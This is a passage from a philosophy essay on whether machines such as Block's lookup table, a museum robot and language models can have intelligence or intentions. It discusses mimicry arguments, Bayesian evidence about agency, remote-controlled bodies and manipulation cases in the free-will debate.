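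The number of replies that programmers must write grows quickly with the length of the conversation. Suppose a person can choose among only 1,000 remarks at each turn. The programmers need 1,000 replies for the first turn and a million for the second, since any of 1,000 remarks may follow each of the first 1,000. For the tenth turn they need 10³⁰. If all eight billion people on Earth wrote one reply every second, they would need about four trillion years to write them all.

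Real conversation offers far more than 1,000 choices. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations for an hour-long test. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott limited each remark to 500 characters and mostly to the 10,000 most common English words, and still counted more than 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn.

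### The intelligence of a toaster

Block concluded that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation. Putnam had dismissed a robot with only a library of routines as uninteresting, but Block used such a machine to support what he called psychologism, the general thesis that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it.

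Block held that two systems could behave alike in every situation they actually meet, and in every situation they might have met, even though one was fully intelligent and the other not at all. This is a much stronger claim than that appearances can deceive, because further questions might eventually expose an ordinary fraud but could not expose Block's machine within the hour it is built to converse.

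Under the thesis, a being can be intelligent without processing information as people do. Block imagined Martians who write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but whose psychology turns out to be quite different from ours. He thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out one kind of processing but does not settle how many other kinds would be enough for intelligence.

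Block also denied that he was giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. Suppose Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and we then learn that he has been copying each one's moves onto the other's board. We would stop treating his play as evidence of genius without changing what we mean by "genius".

Block says in a footnote that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary. The chess example suggests a different reason, that other people supplied its answers, but Block says the machine would be just as stupid if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all. Ziff, by contrast, thought it decisive that a robot's behaviour came from its maker. Block accepted that people might build a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own, just as children's intelligence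 belongs to them however much their parents did to produce it.

### From intelligence to intention

Block was writing about intelligence, and applying his example to intention extends his argument. He took the first step himself by replacing the typed remarks with everything a robot can sense. A camera that records pictures as grids of black and white dots can produce only a finite number of different pictures in an hour, and other sensors are similarly limited. In principle, programmers could therefore list every possible hour of experience and write down what the robot should do at each moment. The robot would then have every behavioural capacity a person has.

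Suppose such a robot works at the museum. At ten o'clock it tells a visitor that it will show her the Egyptian gallery at half past. At half past ten it sets off, finds the main door locked and goes round by the stairs. If an attendant did this, one intention would explain the promise, the setting off and the detour. The attendant would have held that intention for half an hour, and it would have led her to look for another way when she found the door locked. The robot's promise is one entry and its detour is another, which a programmer wrote for a morning that had gone exactly like this one. The robot keeps a record of what has happened so far to find the right entry, but it never works out that the stairs lead to the gallery. The entries fit together because the programmer had the promise in mind when she wrote the detour.

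The entries in the robot's record are independent of one another. A programmer could alter one, so that the robot recited a poem at the locked door, without changing what it would do in any other situation. An attendant's intention connects what she would do in different situations. If she no longer intended to reach the gallery, she would stop looking for her keys and would not ask a colleague for help. This difference is a reason to reject the objection that the record itself is the intention because it leads the robot to the gallery past every obstacle. If intentions are states that guide conduct in this connected way, as the causal theory suggests, the attendant and the robot could behave alike in every possible situation while only the attendant intended to show anyone the gallery.

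Someone could reject this by holding that a thing has an intention whenever assuming that it has one helps people predict its behaviour. On that theory, the lookup robot has intentions, because nobody could predict its behaviour better by treating it as a simple appliance.

The lookup robot is also a better example than the actor who sobs without grieving, because the actor still intends to sob. Block noticed a similar problem with intelligence, since anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. The lookup robot has no mental states with which to pretend, so it can show, as actors cannot, that intelligent behaviour might occur without intelligence, or intentional behaviour without intention.

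It is harder to say whether the programmers' intentions take the place of the robot's. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible answers without being intelligent. The person at the other end of the radio hears the question before she answers it, but the programmers never hear from anybody who uses the machine. A programmer may have intended the robot to help whoever turned up in certain circumstances, but she had no intention about this particular visitor. In the version that came together by accident, the visitor would still get to the gallery even though nobody intended anything.

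### Lines that someone else has whispered

Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine has no intelligence, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour and considers its internal processes irrelevant. He even thinks the example supports a version of behaviourism, and he cites Wittgenstein's suggestion that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

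He compares the machine to a suitor who recites romantic poetry to the woman he hopes to win while another man whispers the lines to him. The machine gives only the answers that its programmers told it to give, just as the suitor only repeats what he hears. We can describe what is wrong with both performances without mentioning a brain or a computer's memory.

The comparison is persuasive because reciting and answering are different, even when the words are the same. But the woman could expose the suitor by sending the other man away, because the suitor would then have to find his own words. Sending the machine's programmers away makes no difference, because the machine already contains everything they had to say. For the hour that it lasts, it can do whatever an intelligent speaker can do. If we still say it is reciting, we are judging it by where its words came from.

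Ben-Yami could reply that the source of someone's words is part of her linguistic behaviour. A witness who reads out a lawyer's statement behaves differently from one who remembers the accident, and the difference isn't hidden inside her skull. If behaviour is understood this broadly, he and Block are closer than they seem, since neither thinks the words alone are enough. They would still disagree about a machine that came together by accident and so repeats nobody's words.

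The suitor also differs from the machine in having an intention. He may not mean the compliments, but he recites them to win the woman. The machine has no purpose of its own in reciting anything.

### A machine too large to exist

Block accepts that nobody could build this machine, at least in our universe as physicists usually describe it, but he thinks his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible. If being intelligent means being able to reply sensibly, then an unintelligent machine with that ability should be as impossible as a married bachelor. But the machine's description contains no contradiction, and only physics prevents it from existing. He adds that if matter were infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, the whole store of conversations might fit into a space the size of a head.

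Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition to exclude such machines. A system would count as intelligent only if it replied sensibly without its task becoming unmanageable as the conversation got longer. Block answered that Dennett had conceded the point by placing a condition on what happens inside the system. Block seems right, although the condition is mild.

Block's answer works against a definition of intelligence, but it has little force against Turing's more modest claim that a good conversation is good evidence of it. Footprints are evidence of a walker even though the wind could conceivably have shaped the sand that way. In *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Stuart Shieber reports his conclusion that no memorising machine could pass Turing's test. He asks for statistical rather than logical proof of intelligence, and makes weak assumptions about what anyone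 could actually build. On this view, a visitor who has talked freely with the museum's robot for an hour may disregard the possibility that it is looking up every answer.

Someone who has talked to a robot for only half a minute can't rule out that it is looking up its replies. With 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a million stored replies would cover the first two turns, and they would fit on a memory card. Most museum visitors say good morning, ask where the toilets are and walk on. A robot that only has to greet them could look up everything it says and does, so a perfect greeting is weak evidence that it intends to greet anyone.

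Block suggested that a much smaller machine might manage longer conversations too, if it combined some stored replies with tricks like ELIZA's and did only as well as a bored or inattentive person. McDermott thinks that people accept such suggestions far too easily. Programs that rely on these tricks lose track of the conversation and are easy to expose, and he sees no reason to believe that adding more tricks would fix this.

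### Machines that work out their replies

A machine that keeps up a long and unrestricted conversation must therefore compute most of what it says. This applies to the language models behind chatbots, since even a trillion stored replies would run out after four turns of the simple game with 1,000 remarks. Block's example does not show that such machines are intelligent or have intentions, but it gives no reason to deny it either. He said that the lookup machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could say little about what this richness was. His example also does not settle whether the robot that learned to crouch when it greeted children has intentions, since nobody wrote an entry for the crouch.

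McDermott argues that even the lookup machine may be more intelligent than it seems. Suppose a program accurately models a person's psychology and has beliefs and intentions of its own. Programmers often make a program faster by replacing a repeated calculation with a longer list of separate instructions. If we did this repeatedly to a program that only had to run for an hour, it would eventually become a huge table. Its behaviour would stay the same throughout, and McDermott sees no plausible stage at which its mental states would disappear.

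A gradual change can remove something without any one moment when it disappears, as when a man loses his hair. Another difficulty is that replacing the model's calculations with fixed replies requires somebody to work out in advance what the model would say in every possible conversation. Any thinking may therefore happen while the table is being made. McDermott himself says that a table human actors had filled with their own replies would only be a recording of the actors' minds, however long ago they had made it. By the same reasoning, a table of the model's replies would seem to be a recording of the model.

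Computing a reply might not be enough for intelligence either. Block imagined a computer that stores the position and velocity of every particle in a philosopher's body, calculates how the particles will move, and makes a robot move in the same way. The robot would talk about philosophy exactly as she does, and nobody would have written its replies. Block thought the machine would be calculating the paths of particles and not doing philosophy, but he admitted that he had only sketched an argument for this. If the computer simulated a museum attendant instead, it might calculate that her arm would rise when a visitor came in, and raise the robot's arm. It would make a new calculation each time, but it might only be predicting what the attendant would do.

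## A copy designed to look like the original

A visitor cannot see whether the museum's robot is pursuing a goal or only predicting what an attendant would do, but she may know why its makers gave it an attendant's manners. If they did so because visitors respond well to attendants, she has less reason to infer anything from the robot's manners than from a person's. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) build an argument on this point in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*.

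A hiker who sees what looks like a rattlesnake can normally assume that it is one. If she has reason to think that imitations are common in the area, she can't be so sure. The snake might be rubber, or it might be a gopher snake, which isn't venomous but shakes its tail in dry brush so that it looks and sounds like a rattlesnake.

### Model, mimic and receiver

In this example the rattlesnake is the model, the gopher snake is the mimic, and any predator that the display frightens off is the receiver. The receiver treats the model's rattling, which it can observe, as a sign of venom, which it can't. The gopher snake has no venom, and it rattles because of how receivers react to its resemblance to the rattlesnake.

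Mimicry in this sense is narrower than copying. If I follow your steps across a stream to keep my feet dry, I am copying you but not trying to get a reaction from anyone. Mimicry also need not fool anybody. A parrot's owner knows that a bird is talking, and a street mime who copies a depressed person's walk wants people to laugh. A mimic may even have the hidden feature itself. Viceroy butterflies resemble monarchs, which are toxic. Some viceroys might also be toxic to some predators, but they would still be mimics if their resemblance to monarchs explained their colours better than their own toxicity did.

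Schwitzgebel and Pober's simplest artificial example is a toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on. When an English speaker says "hello", she normally intends to greet someone. The toy makes the same sound because its designer expected children to react to it as a greeting. The designer may have intended the toy to "greet" children, but that intention does not belong to the toy.

The argument itself is about consciousness:

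1. When one thing mimics another, its observable features are not normally enough to show that it has the hidden feature.
2. Many AI systems, including some robots, mimic features that normally indicate consciousness in people.
3. So nobody can infer from those features that these systems are conscious.

Their main evidence for the claim about AI systems is the way developers train language models. In the first stage, developers train the model only to match human text as closely as possible. Its answers would therefore have been different if people had written different texts about the same world, but not if the world had been different and the texts the same. Similarly, if the museum's robot had learned its manners from film of attendants who bowed, it would bow whether or not visitors liked that.

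Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, gives AlphaGo as an example of a system that is not a mimic. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and its developers wanted it to win, not to look like a Go player. Developers now also reward language models for correct answers and for achieving goals, so these models are no longer pure mimics. Schwitzgebel still thinks mimicry best explains why their output looks human, but he accepts that the mimicry argument would not apply to a machine trained mainly on its success in the world.

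*How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) gave an earlier version of the argument with a stronger conclusion, that we are not justified in attributing consciousness to the mimic at all. This conclusion needed the further premise that any other argument for a robot's consciousness would be highly contentious for the foreseeable future. Schwitzgebel and Pober first posted their paper in November 2024, revised it in December 2025 and January 2026, and published it in *Philosophers' Imprint* in July 2026. In the published version, they still doubt that any other argument would persuade most experts, but their formal conclusion no longer depends on this.

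Schwitzgebel and Pober also accept that a greeting from an alien who stepped out of a spaceship would be good evidence of consciousness. It would be strange luck if humans were the only conscious species among many that behave in equally sophisticated ways, and we have no reason to think anyone designed the alien to resemble us. So a thing's origin affects what we can conclude from its behaviour. Douglas Long made the bolder claim that a robot's origin determines whose purposes it has. Schwitzgebel and Pober take no position on that claim.

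### From consciousness to intention

The toy's missing feature is an intention, and the mimicry argument needs at least one more premise to apply to intentions. Mimicry requires a gap between what the receiver observes and what she infers. If you hold up three fingers and I copy you, I really am holding up three fingers, but if that is the sign of a club, copying it doesn't make me a member. Someone who thinks that having an intention is just a matter of behaving in a suitably predictable way will say that there is no such gap for intentions, and that a good enough copy has a real one. To apply the mimicry argument, one has to deny this, as the causal theory of action does. Block's lookup machine is a reason to deny it too.

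Even then, the argument casts doubt only on the intention that the mimic appears to have. A parrot that says it wants a cracker may not want one, but it may well be trying to get its owner's attention. The gopher snake is also a mimic, and nobody concludes that it isn't an agent. To doubt that a robot is an agent at all, we would have to think that everything it does that suggests agency was designed to create the resemblance. That is true of the toy, which only says "hello". But suppose the museum's robot also steers round pushchairs and returns to its charger when its battery is low. Its makers would have wanted it to avoid collisions and keep running even if it didn't resemble a person. The mimicry argument therefore gives no reason to discount that behaviour, although there may be other reasons to.

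It may also be easier to find independent evidence of intentions than of consciousness. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that the way people ordinarily talk about language models gives some basis for attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to them, because we can understand these states without assuming much about what a mind is. They advise more caution about consciousness. If intentions are like beliefs and desires in this respect, an engineer could look inside a robot for a state that keeps it working towards a goal without first settling what consciousness is.

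### Some illustrative figures

To see what happens to the evidence, suppose 1% of the things an observer might meet are agents, and an agent has a 90% chance of behaving in a human way when she meets it. I chose these figures only to make the reasoning clear, and nobody has measured them.

Out of 100,000 things, 1,000 are agents, and 900 of these behave in a human way. If non-agents do so only once in 1,000 cases, then 99 of the 99,000 non-agents do too. That makes 999 things that behave in a human way, of which 900 are agents. The observer should therefore raise her probability that the thing in front of her is an agent from 1% to about 90%. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

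(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.90

Now suppose that engineers built all the non-agents as imitations, and that these behave in a human way 90% of the time. Then 89,100 non-agents behave in a human way, along with the same 900 agents. The probability that something behaving in a human way is an agent is therefore 900 in 90,000, or 1%, the same as before we observed its behaviour. The behaviour is no longer evidence of agency because agents, which used to be 900 times as likely as non-agents to show it, are now only equally likely to.

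If an observer learns about the imitations after watching the robot, her probability that it is an agent will fall from 90% to 1%. This fall only removes what the behaviour had added, so it isn't evidence against agency. If she had begun at 50% for some other reason, she would return to 50%. To go below her starting point, she would need to see something that non-agents do more often than agents. For example, people sometimes forget to say good morning. If imitations say it 99% of the time and agents 90%, hearing it lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.9%.

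(Learning that somebody manufactured the thing might also lower the starting figure, since most manufactured things are not agents. That would be a separate piece of evidence.)

The observer often won't know whether she is looking at an imitation. Suppose engineers built only one in ten non-agents to imitate people, and the rest behave in a human way once in 1,000 cases. The behaviour then raises the probability that she is looking at an agent to only about 9%. A fairly small proportion of imitations can therefore greatly weaken the evidence, so the hiker needs to know how common they are.

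The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a similar comparison in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*. If a mouse behaves as though it can feel, the best explanation is that it can, because the mouse hasn't studied what people find persuasive. A language model's training data, however, may contain everything it needs to be persuasive. Birch would rather look for signs of sentience in the computations that produce its behaviour, though he doesn't claim to know what to look for.

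In *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, Babic and Wilson (2026) reach much the same view through Mill's argument from analogy. They point out that Mill could not have inferred other minds from similar behaviour if he had believed that a hidden puppeteer was producing it. But they deny that the failure of the analogy shows that AI systems are unconscious, because they think it is far too human-centred to assume that only beings like us can have experiences.

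*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a much more detailed probability model for consciousness, in which evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation counts for more than evidence from its surface behaviour. Its illustrative results for current language models range from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending on which theories are favoured and how the evidence is interpreted. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range shows how sensitive the model is to its assumptions and is not an estimate of the real probability. An observer who tried to replace my 1% with a serious figure for robots would probably have the same problem.

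### When the copy needs the real thing

The example depends mostly on the imitations' 90% success rate, and a critic can object that no mere imitation would do so well for long. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggested in a comment on Schwitzgebel's 2024 post that the best or even the only way to mimic a property may sometimes be to reproduce it. If a butterfly evolved to mimic the monarch's poison and not just its appearance, it would be poisonous.

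Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that a mimic can really have the feature it imitates. They say the obvious way to behave for years as if one had a long-term memory is to have one. They add that a mimic and a receiver can get into an arms race, in which the receiver keeps getting better at spotting imitations and the mimic has to keep improving. Only the real thing could satisfy a receiver that could detect any imitation. But most receivers are much easier to satisfy. A child, for example, is delighted with a toy that says one word.

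So it matters a great deal who watches the museum's robot and for how long. A half-minute greeting is an easy test that a lookup robot could pass. But an attendant who worked beside the robot for a year would see it find doors locked, return to unfinished jobs, and change its plans when the director changed hers. To keep up the resemblance, the robot would need something that kept track of what it had set out to do and found another way when the usual one failed. Those two functions are a large part of what an intention does, according to the causal theory.

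I find this objection more convincing for intentions than for consciousness, because we can say fairly well which behaviour would be hard to produce without a state that works like an intention, but much less well which would be hard to produce without feelings. If only one imitation in 100 in the numerical example could get through the year, while 90% of agents could, a robot that got through it would have about a 48% chance of being an agent, compared with 1% for the easy test.

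Getting through the year would still not show that the robot had the particular intentions it displayed. An undercover detective working as a museum attendant has to make plans and keep promises, and may be excellent with visitors, but he is there to catch a thief. Similarly, a robot might need goals of its own to imitate a helpful attendant, yet have no intention to help.

Failure is not conclusive either. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, which leads the tutor to wonder whether she has memorised the answers. But a single failure may have a different explanation. Language models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. Similarly, if the robot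 stops in front of a locked door, an engineer should check its camera before concluding that it never intended to go through.

Babic and Wilson allow for another exception, in which designers produce human behaviour by duplicating the physical and biological basis of a being we already believe to be conscious. They don't think language models come anywhere near this.

### A perfect imitation

Li (2025), in *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness*, argues for nearly the opposite conclusion. Li imagines a "perfect mimic" that nobody could tell from a human by watching or interacting with it. Anyone who refuses to call it conscious must appeal to something else, such as its private experiences, what it is made of or where it came from. But we don't check any of these before deciding that our neighbours are conscious. Li concludes that we must either accept that the mimic is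 conscious too or give up our reasons for believing in other minds. The argument is about which beliefs are consistent, and Li does not claim that the mimic would in fact be conscious.

The weak point is the treatment of origin. Although we can't observe another person's experiences directly, we can find out that a company designed a robot to resemble people, and that is ordinary evidence. In Schwitzgebel's example, a zoo visitor sees an animal that looks like a zebra. If she learns that the keepers care only about its appearance, she should consider whether they have painted a mule.

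Li replies that it would be absurd to have to inspect everybody's insides. That is true, but we don't have to, because at present hardly any of the people we meet could be robots. If one in ten of them might be, a stranger's friendly greeting would be weaker evidence than it is now, which would be unpleasant but not inconsistent. Li's conclusion is more plausible for intentions, because a perfect mimic would have to deal with every locked door and change of plan, and those are the situations where it would most likely need intentions of its own.

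Grzankowski and colleagues also doubt arguments that use a model's training history to explain away its apparent mind, because they find that these arguments tend to assume what they set out to prove. A model may say that Sacramento is the capital of California because it learned from human texts, but that learning may also have given it the belief. Schwitzgebel and Pober allow for this possibility too. However, Grzankowski and colleagues would attribute undemanding mental states until someone finds a good reason not to, and Schwitzgebel and Pober think that mimicry is such a reason. Closer to Truth's *Behaviourism's Revenge* accepts Schwitzgebel and Pober's point that the sophisticated behaviour of AI systems derives from ours, but leaves open how far we should rely on behaviour when we attribute minds.

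### Children, and a robot with a child's face

Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that the argument does not count against human children, even though children learn a great deal by imitation. In their example, an adult points at an unfamiliar object and says an invented word, "blicket", and the child repeats it. The child has copied the adult, but she says "blicket" because she now knows what the object is called, whereas no intention explains the toy's "hello". Schwitzgebel and Pober add that when children cry, demand food or say no, they are normally expressing unhappiness, desire or reluctance directly.

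This reply doesn't cover everything children do. Many toddlers say "thank you" because it pleases their parents, well before they feel grateful, and that looks very like mimicry. We should not infer gratitude from it, but we have plenty of other evidence that toddlers have intentions, such as the way they resist having a coat put on. Knowing that a behaviour began as a copy therefore doesn't tell us what explains it now. The same is true of a robot that first copied a crouch from film but now crouches only when this keeps children near the entrance.

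Kismet, a real robot discussed in *Can a Robot Smile?* (Proudfoot, 2013), shows how the two kinds of explanation can mix. The engineer Cynthia Breazeal built this robotic head with the exaggerated features of a small child. The child was the model, and the receivers were adults. Breazeal wanted them to behave towards Kismet as they would towards an infant, and they often did. When one man put his face very close to Kismet, it drew back with a look and sound of annoyance. He immediately rolled his chair about three feet away and apologised.

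Breazeal copied the shape of Kismet's expressions from human faces, but their timing depended on the robot's own internal states. Kismet had "drives" that people could satisfy by interacting with it, and it looked sad when somebody took away a toy it was responding to. Someone who knew this could infer from the sad face that a drive was unsatisfied, as a driver infers from a warning light that the tank is nearly empty, but not that Kismet was sad. Proudfoot makes a related distinction between a smile as an arrangement of features, which an emoticon also has, and a smile with the meaning that smiles have in human life. She thinks an infant's smile doesn't fully meet the conditions for the second kind, but comes closer than a robot's.

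Kismet's drives might be better evidence of whether it had intentions than its face. Breazeal designed the drives to guide how the robot dealt with people, and the man in the chair did move back when Kismet showed annoyance. Whether Kismet intended him to move depends on how those drives worked, not on how childlike its face was.

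## A human-looking body moved by remote control

The machinery that produces a robot's behaviour need not be inside the robot. In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a living human body whose nerves are connected by radio to a computer on Mars instead of to a brain. Martians have stored an enormous list of rules in the computer, each giving what a typical human would do in response to a particular stimulus after a particular history. The Body, as Peacocke called it, therefore behaves just as a person would. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, quotes Peacocke's verdict that it has no beliefs, desires or similar attitudes and is "just a Martian marionette".

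Peacocke's Martians filled the computer in advance and need do nothing more once the radio is working, although the word "marionette" suggests that they sit at the controls and choose each movement. The Body is Block's lookup robot made of flesh. If it shakes a visitor's hand at the museum, no Martian need ever have had an intention about that visitor.

Byrne thinks the Martians and the distance are misleading and unnecessary to the story. He says that shrinking the computer and putting it in The Body's skull should make no difference to what we think about The Body's mental life. If it did matter whether thinking beings were in control, an observer would have to find out whether the Martians had minds before she could decide about The Body, and the Martians might turn out to be marionettes of the Venusians, who might be marionettes of the Plutonians. Byrne also doubts that Peacocke's verdict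 was right.

According to *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (Cameron, 2013), Peacocke objected that The Body and its computer have no states related to one another as we ordinarily take beliefs, memories and intentions to be. His reason does not mention the Martians either. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* (Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, 2007) makes a similar complaint about all lookup machines. A woman's thoughts on Tuesday depend partly on her thoughts on Monday, whereas a lookup machine's entries for Tuesday were complete before Monday began.

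Cameron counts The Body as a thinker because she holds that a being has a thought if and only if we could interpret it as having that thought. She says the same of Block's lookup machine, which Ben-Yami objects only repeats what its programmers gave it. Cameron replies that some religious believers hold that God has determined in advance everything people think and do, but they don't conclude that nobody thinks. This would also be a fair reply to someone who objected that the Martians had planned The Body's behaviour. But Peacocke's complaint would apply even if nobody had planned anything, and Cameron accepts that she cannot fully answer it.

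The Body would become a real marionette only if the Martians controlled it. Suppose they watch the museum through its eyes and choose every movement as it happens. When it shakes a visitor's hand, the visitor may notice no difference, but a Martian now intends the handshake. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson mention a similar case, in which distant puppeteers produce the normal-looking behaviour of a woman called Jane. A theory that considers only behaviour might credit Jane with a mind, but a theory that requires most of the causes of her behaviour to be internal would not.

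### At the other end of the radio link

"Internal" can't simply mean "inside the skull". In *Where Am I?*, Dennett tells a story in which his brain sits in a vat and controls his body by radio. When the body picks something up, the intention is still Dennett's, because the brain controlling it is his. In a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, technicians run a computer copy of the brain alongside the original. The two give identical outputs for weeks, and the technicians later connect a new body to the computer instead of to the brain. If a brain can act through a distant body, a computer presumably can too, provided computers can have intentions at all.

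Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson make the same point about an android. Its computer runs a program that mimics a human brain neuron by neuron, so the android behaves much as a person does. They then move the computer outside the android's body, connect the two by radio, and say they think this could hardly matter. They seem to be right. If a museum moved its robot's computer from the chest to the basement, an engineer looking for an intention would be just as likely to find one, though she would have to look in a different place.

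A visitor who learns that a robot works by radio has learned very little until she knows what controls it. It could be a list of rules, a working copy of a brain, or a technician with a lever.

A person who operates a robot remotely need not be the one whose intentions guide it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson adapt John Searle's example of a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. In their version, a man called Tex sits in a laboratory in Dallas with a huge book of instructions in English. A robot in Hong Kong sends him digital information. Tex writes it down, works through the book and types a response, which makes the robot move or speak. The book is detailed enough to serve as a program for the mind of a Cantonese-speaking woman, and they call the resulting person Lin. Tex may not even know that Kowloon exists when the robot enters it.

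They conclude that Lin, who is made up of the book, the robot, the radio and parts of Tex's brain, may well believe that she is entering Kowloon. Searle would disagree, and many people will find it hard to believe that Lin exists. But even they should admit that Tex doesn't intend to go to Kowloon. He intends to follow the instructions and type the right symbols, which he could do equally well if the robot were on a farm. A technician who sees a visitor and pushes a lever to greet him, by contrast, chooses the movement for what it will mean to the visitor.

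Block had used a version of this example in which the whole population of China runs the android's program. Each citizen does the job of one neuron by dialling certain telephone numbers when certain other numbers call them. None of them intends the android to do anything in particular. Many people feel that such a system could not have a mind, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson suspect that this is only because it is so spread out. A clever microbe travelling through a human brain might also see only widely separated objects exchanging simple signals, and conclude that the brain had no intelligence.

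### An intention that somebody else carries out

In an earlier book, from 1979, Peacocke described a case in which the person whose body moves does have an intention. A patient intends to raise her arm. A neurophysiologist reads this intention from her brain, decides to produce the movement, and stimulates the nerves to her muscles. Her arm goes up as she intended, but many philosophers deny that she raised it.

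This is awkward for the causal theory of action, since the patient's own intention did cause her arm to rise. In a deviant causal chain, a suitable mental state causes the matching behaviour, but in a way that prevents the behaviour from being an intentional action. In the best-known example, from Davidson, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he does not loosen it intentionally.

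A defender of the causal theory can try to exclude the climber by requiring a movement to be sensitive to exactly what the agent intends. If the climber had wanted to let the rope out slowly, his nerves might still have made him drop it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* explains that the patient's movement meets this requirement, because if she had intended to lift one finger, the neurophysiologist would have made her do so. Her case is odd because the chain from her intention to her movement passes through another person's intentional action. The philosopher John Bishop called such chains "heteromesial".

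Peacocke ruled out such cases by requiring that the causal chain leading to an intentional action not run through anybody else's intentions. But Bishop describes an assistant who holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The assistant holds them intentionally, so this chain also runs through a second person's action, yet the patient surely raises her own arm.

Bishop thought the difference was who controls the movement. When someone raises her arm, information about its position normally returns to her brain, and she can use it to correct the movement. The assistant doesn't interrupt this feedback, but in Peacocke's example it goes to the neurophysiologist instead of the patient. Bishop therefore required that if feedback returns to anyone, it returns to the agent.

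*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* raises two objections to this. The neurophysiologist could pass on to the patient everything he learns about her arm, and it would still be doubtful whether she was the one moving it. The patient might also get her feedback from mirrors and false images. She could then match her movement to her intention by accident while meeting all of Bishop's conditions.

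Another of Bishop's remarks seems closer to the truth. He says that how the patient's body moves is wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist makes it his policy to match her intentions. The assistant, by contrast, can let go of the wires but can't turn a wave into a salute.

Whether or not the arm's movement counts as the patient's action, she still intends to raise her arm. The neurophysiologist only carries out that intention for her. An onlooker who sees the arm go up and concludes that she intends to raise it is right, and his evidence is good if the neurophysiologist is reliable. So a movement can show what someone intends even if it isn't her action.

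Suppose the museum's robot likewise selects a greeting and sends a technician a request to raise its arm with a lever. If she grants every request without thinking, she is like the assistant with the wires. If she looks at each visitor and decides for herself whether to raise the arm, the greeting is at least partly hers. In both cases the request came from the robot, so an engineer who wanted to know whether the robot intended a greeting would have to examine whatever produced the request. If the technician greets visitors without waiting for a request, the rising arm shows only what she intends.

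A technician might instead press a key marked "greet" and leave the rest to the robot. If the robot is an agent, she has got it to greet the visitor, as a manager might get an attendant to. If it isn't, she has greeted the visitor herself with an elaborate tool. Under either description, somebody told the robot what to do, so we can't use that fact to decide which is correct.

### Professor Plum

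A second person might also interfere earlier, by changing what somebody intends. The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses this possibility in an argument about free will. He wants to show that people are not morally responsible for their decisions if determinism is true, that is, if earlier events and the laws of nature make every decision inevitable. He describes four cases, in each of which Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons:

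1. Neuroscientists can manipulate Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to deliberate, they press a button that makes him reason more selfishly, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. He would not have killed her otherwise.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't manipulate him directly.
3. Plum reasons in this way because of a rigorous upbringing at home and in his community.
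4. Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom stipulates that in every case Plum meets four conditions that other philosophers have proposed for acting freely. Plum acts in character, endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons, and can apply moral reasons to his own conduct. Still, he doesn't seem responsible in the first case. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between any case and the next, and concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either.

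Some critics give a hard-line reply, saying that even the manipulated Plum is free and responsible because he meets the conditions. Critics who give a soft-line reply look for a difference between manipulation and ordinary determinism. Buckareff (2025) gives an unusually strong soft-line reply in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. Pereboom assumes that the manipulated Plum acts intentionally, though not freely, because his thoughts and actions still depend on one another in the normal way. Buckareff argues that Plum doesn't act at all when he "decides" to kill White.

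Buckareff argues that Plum is in the same position as Peacocke's patient. The patient intends to raise her arm, and Plum intends to make up his mind. In each case other people detect the intention and interfere with the brain to bring about the result they want, so the chain from the intention to its outcome passes through those people's intentions. One might object that the neurophysiologist wants what the patient wants, whereas Plum only intended to decide one way or the other. Buckareff replies that the intentions need not match. If Maria intends to give money to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist who would be happy with her giving to any famine charity makes sure that she does, the chain still passes through the neuroscientist's intention.

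Buckareff says this matters because the powers at work in a process determine what kind of process it is. If someone gives a poisoned man an antidote, a poisoning becomes a failed attempt at one. Similarly, he thinks, the neuroscientists turn what would have been a decision into something else. On his account, a person exercises intentional agency only if she acquires an intention of her own in response to reasons and then guides the process herself until she has carried it out. Plum forms his own intention to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide what happens next. Determinism is irrelevant to his argument. Buckareff would say the same if the button only made the murder more likely, and he thinks the ordinary Plum of the fourth case does guide his own decision.

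(Helen Steward has argued that determinism would itself rule out agency, because acting means settling what will happen, and everything would be settled already. Buckareff assumes that she is wrong. If she is right, no robot in a deterministic world is an agent, but neither is its operator.)

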